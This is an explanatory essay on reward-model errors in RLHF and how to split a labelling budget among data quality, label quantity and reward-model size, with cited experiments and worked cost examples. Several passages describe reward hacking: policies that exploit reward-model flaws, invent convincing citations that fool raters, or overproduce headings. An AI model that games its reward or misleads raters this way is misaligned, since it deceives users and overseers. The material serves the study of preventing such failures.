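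Zhang and colleagues also calculated why the best responses matter so much. Rank a prompt's possible responses by true quality from 0 to 1, and suppose the reward model's scores also run evenly from 0 to 1. Let q(u) be the true quality of a response with score u. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the optimized policy's average quality is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/λ) du / (λ(e^(1/λ) − 1))

The exponential gives high scores most of the weight, especially when λ is small and optimization is therefore strong. The formula gives the following averages for a perfect reward model and for two that rank a fifth of the responses in reverse order:

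| Penalty strength λ | Perfect ranking | Best fifth reversed | Worst fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Scoring mistakes among the worst responses have almost no effect, but mistakes among the best ones make quality rise and then fall. The calculation assumes that equally good responses always get the same score, so it doesn't cover reward models that prefer the longer of two equally good responses.

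### Rubrics drawn from strong responses

Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned score with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, to use strong responses without copying their style. GPT-4.1 writes the criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model checks each response against the criteria, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. If the weights are 3, 3 and 1 and a response meets the first and third criteria, its reward is 4/7.

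A basic rubric often gives the same score to two good answers. The researchers therefore score a pool of responses from strong models, show GPT-4.1 the top two and ask it to turn their differences into new or refined criteria. They then rescore the pool and repeat the process. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

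They used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. The table shows the policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on health prompts and its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-curated criteria. It also shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two responses. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last row, the responses came from several strong models.

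| Responses used to refine the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger responses | Agreement, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

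Better responses mainly improved the rubrics' ability to tell strong answers apart, as the calculation suggests. The agreement rates look low partly because ties count as errors. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single refinement peaked early and then declined quickly. With the most refined rubrics, overoptimization still appeared, but only late in training.

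A simpler method may achieve part of the gain. On one set of general prompts, training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses gave a win rate of 35.9%, compared with 39.7% for the best rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. This deliberate choice removes any mismatch between the labels and the final judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about target error. The improvement on HealthBench is more independent evidence, but a rubric will still omit any requirement that its writer doesn't know about.

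### Errors that survive every round

More rounds of labelling cannot teach a reward model a preference it cannot represent. Suppose answers improve up to 300 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. In the first round, the answers have 100 to 200 words, so the model learns a bonus for length and the policy then produces answers of 600 words. Training on labels for those answers turns the bonus into a penalty, and the next policy produces answers of 50 words. Pooling the comparisons from both rounds could stop these swings by bringing the bonus close to zero, but the model would still not learn that 300 words is best. Correcting this capacity error requires a more flexible reward model.

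Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. Ordinary policy optimization treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's responses become part of the reward model's next training set. They derive a correction for this effect, which lowers the reward for responses that the current reward model overrates. In their small neural network experiments, the harmful feedback was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, a penalty based on the correction gave better results than the standard loop. The theory assumes that reward model training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks.

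Target error is a more serious limit. If raters are consistently misled, each round teaches the reward model the same error, and the policy has been trained to produce responses that earn approval. Suppose the first reward model overrates both rambling answers and answers with invented citations. Raters notice the rambling, so rambling answers lose to concise ones 80% of the time, and the retrained model scores them log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points lower. Answers with invented citations beat honest ones 60% of the time, so the model scores them 0.41 points higher. The next policy stops rambling and invents more citations. If it also learns to make the citations more convincing, and answers containing them win 70% of the time, their advantage in the retrained model rises to 0.85 points.

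Anthropic's crowdworkers were susceptible to this kind of mistake. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts much, and the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Optimization can also make raters' judgements worse. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained.

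A developer might mistake this for success, because the reward model's predictions for new responses will match the raters' choices more and more closely. Gold-model experiments cannot reveal the problem because they leave out target error. Detecting it requires better-informed raters to check a random sample of the new responses in each round.

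## How to divide a budget among the options

Few published experiments compare these options at equal cost, and most of those measure only benchmark accuracy. They still give some idea of how much data quality, data quantity and model size each contribute.

### Data quality against reward model size

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 separately on each of 14 preference datasets. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks was 56.8 before DPO. Training on about 500,000 pairs inferred from votes on web forums raised it only to 56.9. Training on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated each response on several qualities, raised it to 61.0.

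They then trained reward models of two sizes on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. The table shows how much each reward model improved results when it picked the best of 16 responses, and how a policy performed after PPO.

| Reward model | Training data | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | School mathematics after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
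| 13 billion | Mixture | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion | UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion | Mixture | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

Trained on UltraFeedback, the larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 but added only 0.6 points after PPO, mostly in mathematics. The extra data helped the small model under best-of-16 and slightly hurt the large one. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the large model had enough capacity to fit the noise in the added StackExchange votes. The models are old, but the experiment is one of the few that vary both reward model size and training data and then train policies.

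In the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 project, curated data raised scores more than larger models did. An earlier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.1 on seven benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues reached 85.8 by training the same base model on their 26 million curated pairs. On those pairs, Qwen3 reward models improved from 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 with 8 billion. The Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same data, so the choice of pretrained model mattered almost as much as a thirteenfold increase in size.

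Adding more preference pairs helped only when they were curated. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting dataset brought no improvement. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The advantage extended to policies trained against these reward models. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 34.4 on four benchmarks after reinforcement learning against an older 27-billion-parameter reward model, and 38.2 with a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data. A Qwen2.5 7B policy averaged 49.0 and 50.2, respectively.

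Part of the benefit comes from the instructions and tools that annotators receive. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and added each set to the data of a reward model that scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. Notes from a language model on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines and AI tools raised it to 3.2. Differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unassisted checking may be zero. Checking facts and running code also takes longer, so each better label costs more.

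### Cheap labels against expensive ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, held the budget fixed and varied how much of it went to good labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for binary classification, first on cheap labels and then on correct ones. The cheap labels came from a much weaker model and cost a tenth as much as correct ones. The table gives budgets in multiples of the price of one correct label. The last column is calculated from the shares of labels they report.

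| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels, share of all labels | Cheap labels, share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

When the budget is small, estimation error dominates. The budget buys too few correct labels to teach the model the task, so cheap labels help more despite their mistakes. Once the model has learned what cheap labels can teach, target error dominates. More cheap labels then add little, and correct labels are a better use of the money.

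The best balance between label quality and quantity depends on model size. On a harder set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. At some budgets, a few good labels are therefore the better choice for the larger model, while the smaller one still needs many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. Classification also differs from reward modelling because there is no policy whose training can exploit the classifier's mistakes.

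Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on example responses and then with DPO. Most of the benefit of AI data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook AI data on general assistance for two of the three models. It never overtook AI data on summarization.

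In some runs, adding more AI data eventually hurt performance. For the Olmo 3 7B model, the win rate on general assistance fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses and a single judge labelled them, so additional pairs probably added little new information.

Another language model judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates, which may favor AI labels if its preferences resemble the labelling model's. On general assistance, it agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 76% of 50 comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. The human data also varied in quality, and every model trained on one dataset, whose preferences were inferred from Reddit votes, performed worse than it had before training.

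Mixing cheap and expensive labels did not help in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, although it did for Mallen and Belrose. The order of training may explain the difference, because Banerjee and colleagues blended both kinds in a single run. Human pairs cost about 130 times as much as AI pairs, so even with 95% of the budget spent on human pairs, the rest bought nearly seven AI pairs for each human one. A developer with both kinds of label therefore has reason to try training on the cheap ones first and finishing with the expensive ones, although neither study tested that order with a reward model under optimization.

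### When weak data is enough

Good preference data does not always require good responses or paid labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and marked the larger model's response as preferred. On 11 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs with DPO matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much stronger models and GPT-4o ratings.

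The labels were free but still useful, because the larger model usually writes the better response, so the difference between the two responses points in the right direction on average. The result challenges spending on strong responses more than spending on accurate labels. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the responses.

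In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Such comparisons teach a model which direction is better but not where to stop, so cheap pairs that all differ in the same way risk this kind of overoptimization.

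The value of a pair also depends on the model that learns from it. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how much training on each pair would reduce a model's loss on validation pairs. Training on pairs with low estimates made models worse, and training on pairs with very high estimates led to overfitting, so the middle third worked best. Since the estimates depend on the model, a pair that helps one model can harm another. Selecting 50% to 64% of the data with a cheaper approximation raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all of it. They trained policies directly rather than reward models, but the differences between models are a reason to repeat data selection after changing the base model.

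Specialized data can also improve a model in one domain while making it worse in others. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, training a Llama model on code preferences raised its score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1. Training on a mixture selected from five datasets produced a higher score than training on the best single dataset, even though the mixture had 30% fewer pairs.

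These experiments provide much more evidence about accuracy than about overoptimization. Mallen and Belrose measured only classification accuracy, and the studies of DPO data measured benchmark scores or win rates at the end of training. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring overoptimization by plotting best-of-n results on tasks with known answers. Quality kept rising with n for all their reward models, except the 1.7-billion-parameter one on a set of difficult science questions. Ivison and colleagues found that longer training kept raising scores on a benchmark judged by a language model while scores on mathematics and precise instruction-following fell. None of the experiments shows how the peak in true quality moves when data quality and reward model size vary together.

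### What labels and larger models cost

| Label | Approximate price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker sample | $1.30–1.55 | Labor cost of a 2022 project, as estimated by Banerjee and colleagues |
| Comparison checked by a trained annotator | $0.10–0.70 | Range reported by Liu and colleagues |
| AI comparison, majority of 32 votes | $0.010–0.019 | Token prices from July 2026, as calculated by Banerjee and colleagues |
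| GPT-4o ratings for Tülu 3 | $0.04 per prompt | About $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, from Geng and colleagues |

The prices for human labels are probably too low for careful work. The crowdworker figure is a minimum and leaves out recruitment and management. Some of the Skywork researchers labelled pairs without pay, and each pair took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes.

A developer has to work out the price of specialist labels from hourly pay and time, because none of these figures covers it. At an assumed $60 an hour, a comparison that takes 15 minutes costs $15, and three opinions on it cost $45. In the earlier example, one expert label reduced random error as much as 1.75 ordinary ones. At $1.30 each, ordinary labels would achieve the same reduction for about $2.30, so a $15 expert label is worth its price only if it also corrects mistakes that ordinary raters share.

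Running a larger reward model can cost little compared with collecting labels. In July 2026, prices were $0.05 per million input tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and $0.29 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Scoring a million responses of 1,000 tokens each, prompt included, would cost about $50 with the smaller model and $290 with the larger. The $240 difference would buy about 185 crowdworker labels. Training, extra memory and engineering time add to the cost, and a developer's own hardware may cost more to run than a commercial service charges.

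A reward model that writes critiques costs much more to run. If the 32-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens per judgement, at $0.59 per million output tokens, and judges every response 32 times, the same million responses cost about $28,000, nearly a hundred times as much as scoring them once.

### A worked allocation

This example uses invented numbers to show how reducing each of the three errors draws on the same budget. True quality has a variance of 1 among the initial policy's responses. The reward model adds three independent, normally distributed errors to it, which are target error with variance T, capacity error with variance C and estimation error with variance E. Its scores therefore have a variance of 1 + T + C + E.

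The best of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction 1/(1 + T + C + E) of that lead in score is true quality, so the expected gain is

2.51 / √(1 + T + C + E)

in standard deviations of true quality. The table shows this gain for two sets of errors with the same total.

| Purchase | T = 0.5, C = 0.3, E = 0.2 | T = 0.1, C = 0.2, E = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
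| None | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Remove capacity error | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Four times as many comparisons | 1.84 | 2.06 |
| Halve the raters' bias | 1.97 | 1.81 |
| Remove capacity and estimation error | 2.05 | 2.39 |

Halving the bias halves every target error, which cuts the variance of those errors to a quarter. The example assumes that four times as many comparisons also cut the variance of the estimation error to a quarter. This is optimistic, because in the gold-model experiments the benefit of more comparisons grew only logarithmically.

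In the left-hand column, halving the bias is the best single use of the budget and adding comparisons is the worst. The order reverses in the right-hand column, although both reward models start out equally accurate.

The last row shows the most that any combination of larger reward models and ordinary comparisons can achieve. With T = 0.5, halving the bias alone comes close to that limit. The purchases also help more in combination. Halving the bias adds 0.19 to the gain while the other errors remain, but 0.32 once they are gone, raising it from 2.05 to 2.36.

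### A rare error that causes a decline

As in the simple case at the beginning, a higher score still means higher expected quality when the errors are normal and independent of it, so the example above cannot produce a decline. That needs a kind of response in which a high score goes together with low quality. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. It gets a score of 8, far above any ordinary response, and has a true quality of −1. Whenever such a response is among the n candidates, best-of-n picks it. With the first set of variances, the expected gain becomes:

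| n | Without the exploit | With the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

At n = 1,000, removing the exploit raises the gain from 0.21 to 2.29, while removing all the capacity error from ordinary responses raises it only to 0.28. A developer who ranks purchases by how much average error they remove would leave the exploit until last, because it adds only 0.08 to the average squared error, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary errors.

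Labeling the optimized responses can correct this cheaply if raters dislike the exploit. At n = 1,000, the exploit appears in 63% of the selected responses, so a sample of 100 would include dozens of examples, while 100 of the initial policy's responses would probably include none. If raters like the exploit, the developer needs better-informed raters to label the same optimized responses.

### Diagnose, price, buy and diagnose again

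A developer should therefore use the diagnostic tests described earlier to measure errors on the responses that optimization selects, then compare the cost of reducing each error. Suppose the tests give estimates of T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and E = 0.2, with no sign of a rare exploit, and the developer already has 20,000 comparisons. The costs and effects below are again invented, except for the price of ordinary labels.

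| Purchase | Cost | Error variance removed | Cost per 0.01 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model, including engineering | $5,000 | 0.30 | $170 |
| 5,000 specialist labels at $15 | $75,000 | 0.375 | $2,000 |
| 60,000 ordinary labels at $1.30 | $78,000 | 0.15 | $5,200 |

The developer should buy the larger reward model first. The first ordinary labels are worth buying next, although the average price of ordinary labels makes them look like a poor purchase. Reducing the estimation variance from 0.20 to 0.19 takes about 1,050 labels and costs about $1,400. Each further reduction of 0.01 costs more, and the price passes $2,000 when the dataset reaches around 25,000 comparisons. The developer should therefore buy about 5,000 ordinary labels before turning to specialists.

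All three purchases together cost $86,500 and raise the gain from 1.77 to 2.21. Spending the same money on ordinary labels alone would raise it only to 1.85.

Developers can't observe these variances directly, so they need small trials. For each option, the developer buys a little of it, retrains the reward model and optimizes the same starting policy against it by the same amount. Well-informed judges who did not supply the training labels then compare the resulting responses. The option to expand is the one that gives the most improvement per thousand dollars. Specialist labels can look less useful than they are if the trial includes too few to outweigh the ordinary labels on the same kind of question, so the developer should concentrate them on one subject.

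Each purchase changes the value of the others, which is why the developer has to diagnose again. A larger reward model usually learns more from every comparison, and a better one leads the policy to new responses with new errors. One benchmark result from the Skywork project illustrates two ways to waste money. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer and guessing scores 50%:

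- the older 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 54.0%;
- a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the curated pairs scored 54.8%;
- an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same curated pairs scored 86.5%.

The large model had probably learned the preference for style in its data, and the smallest model could not make much use of better data. The best result needed both good data and a capable enough model. Size does not explain the whole difference between the smallest and medium models, because they came from different families. However, the 8-billion-parameter model from the smallest model's family also did much better than the smallest model, at 70.1%.

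Developers also need a rule for when to stop adding preference pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs add less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score, while also watching best-of-n curves. If benchmark scores disagree with the judges' verdicts on optimized responses, developers should go by the verdicts, because benchmarks can miss rare exploits.

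### Sending only the hard items to people

AI labels cost about a hundredth as much as human ones, so a developer can label everything with a model and pay people only for the items the model is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) describes one way to find those items. A language model labels all the pairs from general instructions, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores on the same pairs shows which groups of pairs the language model probably mislabelled. People correct those labels, and the cycle repeats. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of full human annotation with a minority of the human work.

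The Skywork pipeline also collects more labels where the reward model does poorly. It retrieves up to eight similar new pairs for each pair that the reward model got wrong, but only one for each pair that the reward model got right with 90% confidence. Language models then label the new pairs, using human-checked examples as a guide.

Liu and colleagues measured how often different methods reproduced the verified labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of them, people without AI tools matched 81%, and language models with human guidance and similar examples matched 93%. On subjective questions the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%, in the same order. Annotators had used AI tools to produce many of the verified labels, so the comparison favors the combined method.

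The project's sample budget of $50,000 leaves no money for the several million automatically filtered pairs it includes. It spends $25,000 on 50,000 human-checked pairs at $0.50 each and the other $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each. If filtered pairs cost $0.01 each, $50,000 could instead buy 50,000 human-checked pairs, 200,000 AI labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs.

The model's uncertainty is a convenient way to find the hard items. Mallen and Belrose used their correct labels on the examples the model was least sure about and reached 79% accuracy at a budget of 257, compared with 77% for random examples. That difference is within the margin of error, and the advantage disappeared at larger budgets. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) learn how to divide a budget between ground-truth labels and comparisons by minimizing the variance of the final estimate.

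Relabeling only the pairs a model is unsure about leaves its confident mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pairs for $1,000. It is unsure about 20,000 and gets 40% of them wrong, and it is confident about the other 80,000 and gets 5% wrong, for a total of 12,000 mistakes. Ordinary raters who are right 84% of the time relabel the unsure pairs for $26,000, which reduces the mistakes there from 8,000 to 3,200, but the 4,000 mistakes among the confident pairs remain. Human labels for all 100,000 pairs would have cost $130,000 and contained 16,000 mistakes.

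The 4,000 confident mistakes remain, and they are the more dangerous ones if they follow a pattern that a policy can exploit. Ordinary raters are poor at finding them because they would disagree with the model on 19% of a random sample of confident pairs, mostly through their own mistakes. If specialists who are right 95% of the time check 400 confident pairs at $15 each, they disagree with the model on about 38, and the model is wrong on about 19 of those. A second specialist can review the disputed pairs for another $570. If the model's mistakes have something in common, such as invented citations, the developer can search all the confident pairs for it and send the matches to specialists.
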